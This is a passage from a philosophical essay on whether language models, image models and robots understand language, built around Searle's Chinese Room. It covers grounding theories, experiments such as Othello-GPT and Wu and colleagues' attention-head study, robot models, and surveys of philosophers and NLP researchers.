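Rhee thinks that models may have a derivative kind of reference, but not human reference or understanding. This caution seems wise, because a rule book good enough for the room to pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to distinguish the two Parises. If such abilities were enough for understanding, the original room would understand Chinese, as the systems reply claims.

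### Being wrong about hamburgers

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a model's vectors can be about anything without a person to interpret them. This is Harnad's symbol grounding problem with vectors in place of symbols. They point out that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different links:

| Kind of grounding | What it links "hamburger" to |
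|---|---|
| Referential | Hamburgers |
| Sensorimotor | Inner records of how hamburgers look, taste and feel to hold |
| Relational | Other words, such as "bun" and "beef" |
| Communicative | What two people in a conversation have settled on meaning by it |
| Epistemic | Stored facts, as in a database of menus |

Only the first link reaches a hamburger. The others connect one representation with another, which leaves open what makes the second one about hamburgers. Coelho Mollo and Millière use this argument against Harnad, who wanted to ground words in what a system senses. The argument is a little unfair to him, since he wanted the system to pick out real hamburgers, not just store images of them. According to Rhee, Coelho Mollo and Millière recognise this in the final version of their paper, where they also count direct contact between sensors and the world as sensorimotor grounding.

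That final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for referential grounding. A system's inner states must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, training or some other selection process must have given them the function of carrying it. The second condition makes mistakes possible. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire isn't an error, because carrying that information isn't its function. Some neurons in the visual part of the brain evolved to detect edges, so it is an error when one of them fires and there is no edge.

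For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière again point to the writers. Hardly anyone has come across enriched uranium, but people can think about it because they have heard or read about it, and a model is connected to it through other people's words in the same way. The text also preserves some of the world's structure. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed the text model GPT-3 a few colour words with their computer colour codes, and it then did well at giving the codes for other colour words. It may have seen such codes in training. But they ran a similar test with directions on a small grid of typed characters, and GPT-3 coped even when they rotated the grid, which is harder to explain by memory.

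The second condition involves the people who judge the answers. After the first stage of training, companies commonly have workers rank several answers to the same question. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the company then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. If the workers prefer true answers, an answer's success depends partly on what hamburgers are like. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the language model's states that helped produce true answers now have the function of carrying information about hamburgers, and can fail to do so.

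Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that theories of this sort were designed for animals. A frog that mistakes shadows for flies goes hungry, so which frogs survive depends on the flies themselves. Language models are selected by people, not by the things they describe, such as hamburgers, and Cojocariu argues that the model borrows people's connection with the world without gaining one of its own.

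The difference matters when the workers are wrong. If they all believed that hamburgers contained ham, they would reward the model for saying so, and it would be hard to tell whether the function of its states was to track hamburgers or the workers' opinions about them. But a child with equally mistaken parents would learn the same falsehood, and nobody would conclude that the child's word "hamburger" wasn't about hamburgers, though the child could also check the claim by taking a hamburger apart.

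Schüle has another reason to doubt that the rankings matter so much. He thinks training on them mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representation of language much as it was, since earlier models had similar abilities without it. If he is right, a model's vectors could start to be about hamburgers when hardly anything inside the model had changed. Followers of Putnam already accept from Twin Earth that what a word refers to can differ without any difference inside the speaker. But reading a dictionary changes what the operator can do.

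Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative argument that doesn't depend on the rankings. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in Othello, a board game with black and white discs. They could work out the positions of the discs from the model's internal states, and changing those states changed the moves it predicted. The model had learned to track the board in order to predict legal moves.

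Othello is a favourable case, though, because the game is little more than its structure. People can play it with sixty-four saucers and a bag of bottle tops if they follow the rules. A hamburger also depends on what it is made of, so no arrangement of bottle tops would be one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that grounded inner states may be an important step towards understanding but are probably not enough for it. They don't claim that a text model would be shown to understand anything if all these arguments succeeded.

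### Getting round the problem, or cheating at it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. A person consults reliable texts and interprets them. Alternatively, the person puts the question to a model and interprets its output. Write $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ for the claims that an ideal reader in situation $h$ could draw from the texts, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ for the claims that come out of the model. The model has succeeded if

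$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h),$$

so that it adds nothing the texts don't support. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. A true answer with no support in the texts also fails, while a false one passes if the reliable texts happened to contain the mistake.

In this scheme, people also have an arrow that runs directly to the world and stands for experience. The model has no such arrow. Floridi and colleagues say it learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. The texts already had meaning because their writers had put it there.

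The diagram shows this difference but doesn't explain why it matters so much. Most people, like the model, learned that Paris is the capital of France from someone else's words. Floridi and colleagues count that as a real connection with Paris for people because the words came from others who had one. The model's training text came from the same people, so the difference must lie in the reader.

Harnad's *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* distinguishes direct grounding, in which a learner finds out by trial and error how to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, from indirect grounding through definitions. As with the grounding sets of real dictionaries, the learner needs some directly grounded words to start with, and Harnad thinks about a thousand might be enough. A text model has none, so he denies that it can ground any words through definitions.

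Harnad also dislikes the phrase "getting round the problem", and calls what models do cheating, since they pass T2, the test by written conversation, using crib notes taken from nearly everything people have written. Accepting that they pass is a considerable concession, because he had suspected that no machine could pass T2 without the bodily abilities that T3 tests. He can still say that good writing is poor evidence of grounding, but he can no longer say that a machine's writing would reveal its lack of grounding.

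His remark that the source of a definition doesn't have to understand it, as long as the learner does, applies directly to the operator. An operator with a language model on the desk could ask which sense of 点 the story needs, or what 被 does to a sentence. The operator would probably learn Chinese faster this way than with any dictionary, even if the model understood its answers no more than a dictionary understands its definitions.

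### Adding pictures

Few leading models now work with text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) even uses the term "large language model" for systems that also take images.

In one common design, a program cuts a photograph into small square patches and a separate network turns each patch into a vector. The language model receives these vectors along with those for the words. Training on photographs that people have captioned or discussed adjusts its weights until it can predict the words from the pictures. Light from a real hamburger has then affected the model's input without a writer having to describe it first. But a person took the photograph, and another wrote "hamburger" underneath.

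Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked inside small models to find out how they connect a word with a scene. They began with transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about the scene such as "takes book from mother". They gave every word two unrelated numbers, one for when it appeared in a note and another for when somebody said it, so the model started with no link between the "book" in the scene and the "book" in the conversation.

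After training, they tested 100 common nouns. The model might receive a note that a child asked for a new book, followed by the child's words "I love this", and had to predict the spoken word "book". In the comparison, the note mentioned some other object, such as a toy. For each noun $v$, they measured how much the right note helped:

$$G(v) = \text{average of } \log \frac{P(v \text{ spoken} \mid v \text{ in the scene})}{P(v \text{ spoken} \mid u \text{ in the scene})},$$

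where the average covers ten pairs of sentences and each of the other 99 nouns $u$. If the scene makes no difference, $G(v)$ is zero.

The score rose steadily during training. At first it was closely related to how often the two versions of a word had appeared near each other, but this relation weakened while the score kept rising, so the model wasn't just counting those appearances. An older kind of network, which has to compress everything it has read into a running summary, hardly learned the connection.

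Wu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain many units called attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. In a twelve-layer model, an average of about seven heads, mostly in the middle layers, carried information from the object in the scene to the place where the model had to predict its name. Switching them off raised surprisal, a measure of how improbable the right word is according to the model, from 4.77 to 5.62, which means the word's probability roughly halved. Switching off the same number of other heads made no real difference.

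The experiment is careful, but its "scene" consists of words. The model learned to match one set of unfamiliar symbols with another, as the operator who reads only Hungarian could with an English–Chinese dictionary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work is about how symbols connect with other symbols.

They therefore repeated it with photographs and conversations about them. The network that turned the photographs into vectors had learned only from images, so it could not have introduced any words. For comparison, they used another program to repaint the part of the picture that contained the object. The original picture still helped the model predict the word, though less than the written notes had. At the end of training, surprisal was 7.69. It rose to 8.96 when they switched off an average of 34 heads that carried information from the object's part of the picture,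 and to 8.11 when they switched off the same number of other heads.

Here a word depends on the right part of a picture, and we can identify the mechanism that connects them. This evidence would have suited Simon and Eisenstadt, who wanted to judge understanding by looking at a program's procedures. Wu and colleagues also think they have met Harnad's demand for a causal link, where earlier studies had found only correlations. They have shown a causal link between the picture and the word, while the camera supplies the one between the object and the picture. Harnad would still ask for the ability to act on the object, which the model lacks.

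Learning from pictures also makes models' judgements about words more like people's. *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (Qihui Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from thousands of people. The scales included how emotional a word is, how much people experience the thing it names through each sense, and how much they use their hands, feet or mouth with it. The models were closest to people on scales unrelated to the senses or the body, further away on the senses, and furthest away on bodily action. Models that had learned from images did better on the scales connected with vision, but they also differed from the other models in size and training, so pictures may not explain the whole improvement.

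We would expect this pattern if text leaves out some of what people know about hamburgers, and if photographs supply part of what is missing. Blind people's knowledge of colour had similar gaps. But a rating is also a string of tokens, so a model could in principle learn to match people's ratings perfectly from a large enough table of them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to argue that training a model on more of the senses doesn't necessarily give it more grounding. Suppose millions of people have an implant from birth that records everything they sense and every movement they make. Engineers train a model on the recordings, and it learns to continue any of them so well that nobody can tell the continuation from a real life. The model connects "hamburger" with the smell of onions and the feel of a soft bun. But it has only predicted the next piece of a recording, as a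 text model predicts the next token, and has never interacted with the things that caused the recordings.

The example is effective against anyone who thinks grounding depends on how many kinds of data a system receives. It is less effective against Harnad, who asks what a system can do with hamburgers, because this system can't do anything with them.

### From instructions to movements

A robot model receives camera images, an instruction and readings of the robot's joint positions, and it produces the next movement instead of the next word. Much of the training data comes from people who steer a robot's arms by remote control while the robot records the camera images and the arm movements. The model learns which movements usually follow from a given view and instruction. When it runs by itself, each movement changes the camera view, and the model uses the new view to choose the next movement.

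Google DeepMind's RT-2, introduced in 2023, shows how little a language model has to change to do this. Its engineers wrote each movement as a short string of whole numbers that set how far the gripper should move, turn and open. They then trained a model that already worked with text and images to produce these strings as if they were words in another language. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model that didn't start from a language model. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, RT-2 chose a toy dinosaur, though no robot in its training data had carried out that instruction.

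Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, tested its π0.5 model in 2025 by having it tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. The company also trained versions without some of the data. Leaving out the pictures and text from the web reduced performance most when the robot had to deal with unfamiliar kinds of objects.

When π0.5 correctly picks up a kind of object that no robot in its training data has touched, the link between the word and the object comes partly from other people's photographs and captions, which help the robot find the object. It then grips the object using what it has learned about gripping other things. The operator with the picture dictionary can similarly use a photograph to find the right thing on a shelf, but has a lifetime of experience handling things, while the robot relies mainly on recordings of people steering robots.

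In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish two sorts of robot. In the first, a language model translates requests into commands for a separate controller, and the controller's movements give the model's words no new link with the world. In the second, which includes Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's models, the system is trained on seeing, moving and succeeding together. Some of its inner states survive training because they help the robot bring about the right result. This answers Cojocariu's objection about the frog better than anything a text model does, since a gripper that closes two centimetres to the left of the hamburger will miss it regardless of what anyone thinks.

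Harnad says direct grounding requires trial and error, which copying recorded movements doesn't provide. Physical Intelligence came closer in November 2025 with a version called π*0.6, which also learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, this more than doubled how much the robot got done in a given time. A robot that gets better at handling coffee cups through practice meets Harnad's requirement in a small way, but it is still very far from T3, which covers everything people can do.

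The roboticist Luc Steels made a similar claim in 2008, when he announced that the symbol grounding problem "has been solved". He based this on robots that developed shared words for things by interacting with one another. Müller replied that such a robot is still a purely syntactic device of the kind Searle attacked, and that it communicated successfully only by the programmers' standards. He added that a model of lactation doesn't produce milk. That comparison suits a simulated robot better than a real one, which can do physical tasks such as making lunch. His objection about standards is harder to answer, because people also decide what counts as success for today's robots, and a robot is no worse off when it fails. Müller would count these machines as progress on his easy problem, reproducing what meaning enables people to do, but not on the hard one.

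Floridi and colleagues also doubt that today's robots have the link. They accept that a robot could partly solve the grounding problem by forming its own connections with the world, but say that today's robots process only "digital representations of sensor data". They add that camera files are made by people. That is true of a photograph from the web, but not in the same way of what a robot's camera records as the robot reaches for a bun. The signals from our own eyes are also representations of a sort, so Floridi and colleagues need to explain why digits are worse than nerve impulses. Their main answer is that people have experience, which is the same worry about consciousness that Searle and Harnad raise, and better sensors won't remove it.

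### The operator works through the numbers

Everything these models do between input and output is arithmetic, so the operator could do it by hand. One of the models Wu and colleagues examined, LLaVA-1.5, has seven billion weights and turns a photograph into 576 vectors. Processing each vector takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. At one step a second, the operator would need about a quarter of a million years to process a photograph of a hamburger, and more than 400 years for each token of the answer.

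In that time, the operator could notice that certain totals in the middle of the calculation were high whenever the answer would contain 汉堡包, and could trace them back to particular patches, as Wu and colleagues did. Wu and colleagues, however, knew what was in the photographs. The operator would learn that one group of numbers leads to another, but not that either had to do with food.

A supporter of Searle would say that this settles the matter for text, images and robots alike. Training produced the rules for connecting pictures with words, but the origin of a rule book makes no difference to the person following it. The supporter could also grant that a robot's movements have real effects and that its words refer to hamburgers, since the robot in 1980 had arms and legs too. But the supporter can't rely on the operator's ignorance alone, for the reasons given in discussing the two operators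 who had a tape and a screen.

Harnad's followers would say that the text model has no link of its own, and that the image model can sort photographs but can't do anything with what they show. They would say that the robot has a few direct links, and that the operator's report is no evidence either way about whether it understands, because the operator does none of its sensing or moving. This last verdict is awkward for Harnad, who had hoped that sensing would turn out to affect a capable robot throughout. In today's robots, the camera turns light into digits and a computer does the rest by arithmetic, as in the simple case that made his argument look weakest. If robots built this way go on improving until they pass T3, his argument will depend on an inexpensive camera.

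An externalist, who thinks that meaning depends on a system's connections with its surroundings, has no reason to consult the operator, because nothing on the operator's desk shows where the numbers came from. On this view, a text model's words may already refer to hamburgers through the people who wrote about them, and a robot's inner states may do so with less help from people. It is harder for the externalist to say exactly what those states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn in their post that a model may divide up the world in ways that don't match human concepts. A robot might, for example, pick up the plastic hamburger from a restaurant's window display and serve it to a customer. If the function of its states is to track hamburgers, it has made a mistake. If training gave them the function of tracking round, brown, layered things that fit the gripper, it hasn't, and the customer's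 word 汉堡包 refers to something different from what the robot's states track.

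## Do the additions make it harder to deny understanding?

A robot that fetches a hamburger on request, even a plastic one, is harder to dismiss than a rule book. But "harder to deny" could mean that fewer people are willing to deny that the robot understands, that those who deny it lose an argument they had relied on, or that their denial contradicts something else they believe. A friendly face, for example, might convince many people that the robot understands without weakening any of Searle's arguments.

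### Who gains from each addition

The answer also depends on whose understanding we mean. In the table below, the dictionaries and pictures lie beside the rule book, and no rule mentions them.

| Case | Operator | System | Computer running the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare room | Learns no Chinese by following the rules | Gives good answers | Gives the same answers |
| Bilingual dictionary | Learns many words, if they read English | No change | No change |
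| Monolingual dictionary | Learns nothing by looking words up, but may guess a few from patterns | No change | No change |
| Pictures | Learns words for things that are easy to show | No change | No change |
| Robot with digits | Gets more symbols and learns no Chinese | Can find and handle hamburgers | Receives camera data and controls the limbs |
| Robot with a screen | Sees what the camera sees and gradually learns Chinese | Same as the robot with digits | Same as the robot with digits |

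Dictionaries, pictures and the screen help only the operator. The camera and limbs help only the robot and its computer.

If understanding a word is knowing what it means, an operator who has learned that 汉堡包 means "hamburger" understands that word. Someone who accepts this definition can still consistently deny that the operator understands Chinese, since knowing one word isn't knowing a language.

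Searle can still argue from the bare room, where the operator has no dictionary, that the system doesn't understand. The robot is harder for him to argue against because the operator can't memorise its camera, though he could still be right without that argument. The philosopher Vadim Vasilyev suggests that we may credit the room with an understanding mind once it has devices for gathering outside information. Sepetyi (2017) rejects this in *Can the Chinese Robot Think?* and offers further arguments for Searle's side.

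Whether someone can consistently deny that a robot understands depends on their theory of understanding. Someone who thinks understanding consists entirely of links to things and the ability to use words could hardly deny it to a robot that passes T3, but Searle could, because he also requires the causal powers of a brain.

### What philosophers and language researchers think

The largest survey of philosophers to cover the room took place in October and November 2020. The question, as it appears in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was only "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" Of the about 1,030 philosophers who answered, 67% accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 18% chose "understands", and 15% gave another answer.

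The question doesn't say whether it is about the operator or the system. A supporter of the systems reply who thought it was about the operator would answer "doesn't understand", and so would Searle. The 67% therefore may include people who disagree about almost everything else in this debate. The respondents were also less hostile to machines in general than the figure might suggest. When asked which groups have some conscious members, 39% included future AI systems and 27% ruled them out. (Only 3% included the AI systems of 2020.)

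Nobody asked these philosophers about a room with a dictionary or a camera, but a survey of researchers who work on computers and language comes closer. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked 327 of them whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense" (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). Among those who took a side, 51% agreed. The figure rose to 67% when the model could also learn from sources such as images and data from sensors and motors.

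The additions seem to make some experts less willing to deny that understanding is possible. But the gap between regions was nearly twice as large as the effect of adding images and sensors. For the text-only model, 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans were also over-represented, so the true figure for the field was probably below 51%. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined. They also carried out the survey before ChatGPT came out, so opinions may have changed a good deal since.

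### Jimmy and the blue box

Philosophers have also tested what people without philosophical training think of robots. Sytsma's *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* describes several experiments about Jimmy, a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. Someone instructs Jimmy to put a coloured box in front of a door, and he does it correctly, even when the boxes have changed places.

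In 2010 Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that people tended to say that Jimmy saw red but to deny that he felt pain. Most people still said he saw red when the researchers printed the story badly to make them think harder, so that answer doesn't seem to be just a snap reaction.

Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that people said "saw" only because they had no other way to report that Jimmy had picked out the right box. So they gave people a list of statements that included "detected green" and "identified the green box". Now 7 of 25 people agreed that Jimmy saw green. But only 16 of 28 agreed that Timmy, an ordinary student who did the same task, saw green, which suggests that the list was flawed.

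Sytsma repeated the experiment with 90 people and a blue box. This time 42% said that Jimmy "saw blue". When he changed the statement to "saw the blue box", to match the others on the list, just over half agreed. Jimmy's camera was the same throughout, so changing a few words can affect people's judgements as much as we might have expected new equipment to.

None of the statements was about understanding language, although Jimmy had followed a spoken or written instruction. It would have been easy to add "Jimmy understood the instruction".

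People's judgements of language models are also easy to shift. In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people watched short videos that presented the same models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video were more likely to attribute a wide range of mental capacities to the models.

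### A test of the dictionary

There seems to be no study that asks people to judge the room with and without a dictionary. It would be simple to run. One group could read about the bare room, another about an English-speaking operator with an English–Chinese dictionary, and a third about the operator who has the same dictionary but reads only Hungarian. Everyone would then answer three separate questions:

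- Does the operator know what 汉堡包 means?
- Does the whole system understand the Chinese story?
- Would a computer running the same program understand it?

The dictionary should make people much more likely to say that the English-speaking operator understands, but hardly more likely to say so of the Hungarian one. The question about the computer works as a check, because the program doesn't use the dictionary. If people who had read about the dictionary were still more likely to say that the computer understands, they would probably be carrying over their judgement of the operator.

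The study would need about 275 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 18% to 28% in the share who credit the computer with understanding. It should also include some readers of Chinese, with the languages swapped, because they can read 汉堡包 and don't see it as a squiggle.

### Looking for a second mind

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Kaernbach published an experimental test of the second-mind idea in 2005 and got negative results. He tested people in a position like the operator's instead of asking others to judge that position.

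His participants learned to do arithmetic in a finite field, a limited set of numbers that we can add, subtract, multiply and divide without leaving the set. For example, on a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, three plus four is two. Kaernbach used letters instead of numbers, so if A to E stood for 0 to 4, the rule would be that D and E give C. The participants first looked up the rules in a table and then memorised them, as the operator does in Searle's answer to the systems reply.

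They mastered the rules but did not report knowing what the letters meant. Kaernbach then compared their response times with those of people who did know, and found no trace of unconscious knowledge of the meanings. The two groups' response times followed very similar patterns, but he could explain this by how much people had to hold in memory and by earlier items making some responses quicker, without assuming that the uninformed participants were unknowingly doing arithmetic.

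This is good evidence that people can follow rules without understanding them, which few of Searle's critics doubted. It is weak evidence against a second mind, because McCarthy and Cole had in mind a program that can hold a conversation and would not expect an addition table to produce a mind. Arithmetic is also an awkward subject for such a test, because the rules alone can reveal much about what the symbols mean. If A stands for zero, adding A to any letter leaves that letter unchanged, and a participant who notices this already knows much of what there is to know about zero. Noticing a similar pattern in the use of 汉堡包 ("hamburger") would not teach the operator about beef.

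Participants in the comparison group knew what the letters stood for, so they were rather like an operator with a dictionary. Yet their response times looked much like everyone else's, so an observer would have had trouble identifying them from the times alone.

### Changing the details

Dennett called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump" in his 1980 reply to Searle. He meant that the story draws out a strong reaction without proving that the reaction is right. He advises thinking of such a story as a device with knobs and turning each one to see whether the reaction changes, an approach he credits to Douglas Hofstadter.

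Adding the dictionary turns one of these knobs. It rightly changes our verdict on the operator, because the operator has learned something. But if our verdict on the robot changes when we add a screen that its program doesn't use, we have probably been judging the operator all along.

Cole imagines a variation in which each of his own neurons is conscious and knows only that its neighbours keep dousing it with chemicals. The neurons would find it incredible that this could produce someone who understands English. Even if they thought only in Chinese, Cole would still understand English. The example shows that a part can be badly mistaken about the whole. It doesn't show that the room understands, because we have other reasons to think that Cole understands English.

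Restrepo (2012), in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room*, swaps the languages, so that a man who reads only Chinese follows rules for answering in English. Restrepo thinks English-speaking readers can judge this case better because the symbols don't look meaningless to them. He argues that the man understands English, since he would pass every test psychologists might give him. For example, if they asked him in Chinese what "bank" means, he could describe both the side of a river and the place where people keep money, because the rule book would contain the answer.

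But the man can read this last answer, because it is in Chinese. The rule book has in effect given him an entry from a bilingual dictionary, and he could learn the word from it just as Searle's operator could from an ordinary one. In Searle's room, the rule book never produces an answer in the operator's own language.

Another knob controls how fast the man works. Restrepo takes an estimate of the brain's computing power and supposes that the man moves one centimetre for each operation. To match the brain, he would have to travel a hundred billion kilometres a second, more than 300,000 times the speed of light. Dennett argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because an animal that takes years to notice a predator isn't intelligent in any useful way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed, and he seems to be right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster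 than we do, we would still understand our own languages.

The room's slowness might still explain why it seems so unlikely to understand. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland imagine a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell held that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Waving the magnet produces such waves, but the room stays dark. The man would be wrong to conclude that Maxwell was mistaken, because the waves oscillate roughly a hundred trillion times too slowly for anyone to see. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks Searle makes the same mistake by slowing down the computation until we no longer recognise it as understanding.

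The comparison shows that our reaction to the room could be wrong, but showing that it is wrong would require a theory of understanding as well supported as Maxwell's theory of light, and nobody has one.

### Can a theory overrule an intuition?

Block also thought that Searle's argument depended on intuitions about which things can think. He argued that we should sometimes overrule such intuitions, and that we might have to adjust our concept of understanding if science showed that people and certain robots belonged to the same natural kind. Biologists made a similar change when they overruled the common view that whales were fish.

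Searle replies that the study of the mind starts from basic facts, for example that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that denies them is false. We may say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, but only because we built it for our own purposes and describe it in terms of them. He says cars and adding machines understand nothing because "they are not in that line of business". He needs only clear cases like these for his argument.

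It is reasonable to say this about thermostats, and about an operator who can't tell us in English what happened to the hamburger. (Hauser objects even here that someone can think they understand nothing and be wrong.) But a system that can discuss hamburgers in fluent Chinese isn't a clear case of either kind. Searle has to infer from the operator's ignorance that the computer lacks understanding, and his critics can accept all his clear cases while rejecting that inference.

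Block's point also has limits. It justifies changing our minds once we have a good enough theory, but biologists could cite whales' lungs and milk as evidence that whales are mammals. No one has yet made an equally convincing discovery about programs.

### Is it only about a word?

Pinker has a more dismissive explanation. He says Searle is only exploring facts about the English word "understand", which people are reluctant to use unless certain typical conditions hold. He thinks it doesn't matter scientifically whether we use the word for the room.

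The philosopher Cheryl Chen illustrates those conditions in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). When someone says "It's raining", we assume that they know about weather, have felt rain on their skin, and have perhaps been annoyed that they forgot an umbrella. Chen thinks genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. Pinker could say that a robot with a camera meets more of the usual conditions than a rule book does, so we become more comfortable using the word "understand".

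Pinker's explanation can't be complete, because the dictionary changes what the operator knows, whether or not we call that change understanding. Before reading the dictionary, the operator couldn't tell a friend in English what the Chinese story was about, and afterwards they can. Pinker's explanation works better for the computer. If the experiment with the dictionary showed that people were more willing to say that the computer understands, although nothing about the computer had changed, they would only be using the word "understands" more generously.

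Some researchers try to avoid the problem by asking narrower questions. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues offer a framework for this and say that language models seem to have some understanding of language, and image recognition systems some understanding of objects. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) counts both "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as mistakes. It credits current models with "functional understanding" in limited areas, because they can generalise and reason in several steps, but not with the kind that comes with human experience. Searle would probably ask whether functional understanding is literally understanding, or understanding only in the loose sense in which we say an automatic door knows when to open.

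### Finding out how the robot works

Searle conceded that we would be unable to resist crediting a humanlike robot with a mind, so he agreed that a body can make understanding harder to deny in practice. But he thought this effect would and should disappear once we learned that the robot ran on a program.

The prediction is doubtful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it would have to hold even if your husband or wife of many years turned out to be a robot. Pinker mentions an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in which a man falls in love with his companion despite knowing from the beginning that she is an android. Fiction is weak evidence, but about half of Sytsma's participants said that Jimmy saw the box, even though they knew he was a robot. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) notes that many people feel compelled to treat language models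 as if they had inner lives like ours, although it is widely known that they are programs.

Whether we *should* change our minds is a separate question. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) uses the term "architectural debunking" for arguments that a description of how a system works undermines claims about its mind. Pinker describes a science fiction story in which aliens make such an argument about us, unable to believe that we think because our heads are full of meat. Searle can say that the aliens are prejudiced against a material, whereas he objects to explaining understanding by a program alone. But even a complete account of how our brains work would not show that we understood nothing, just as an account of someone's neurons would not show that they weren't hungry.

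*Large Language Models* (2023) argues that nobody outside the room would notice if someone who knew Chinese replaced the operator, since the answers would be the same. It concludes that claims about "real" understanding concern something we can't observe from outside. This is too pessimistic about the operator, whom we can ask in English what 汉堡包 means. But it fairly describes our position with the robot, where there is no one else we can question in a second language.

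Searle's concession also suggests that the order in which we learn the facts matters. We get to know the humanlike robot before he reveals its program, but in the Chinese Room we see the rule book before we read the answers. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same facts about a robot, showing one group its conversation first and the other its program first. If the groups still disagreed about whether it understood once they had all the facts, the disagreement could not be due to the robot itself.
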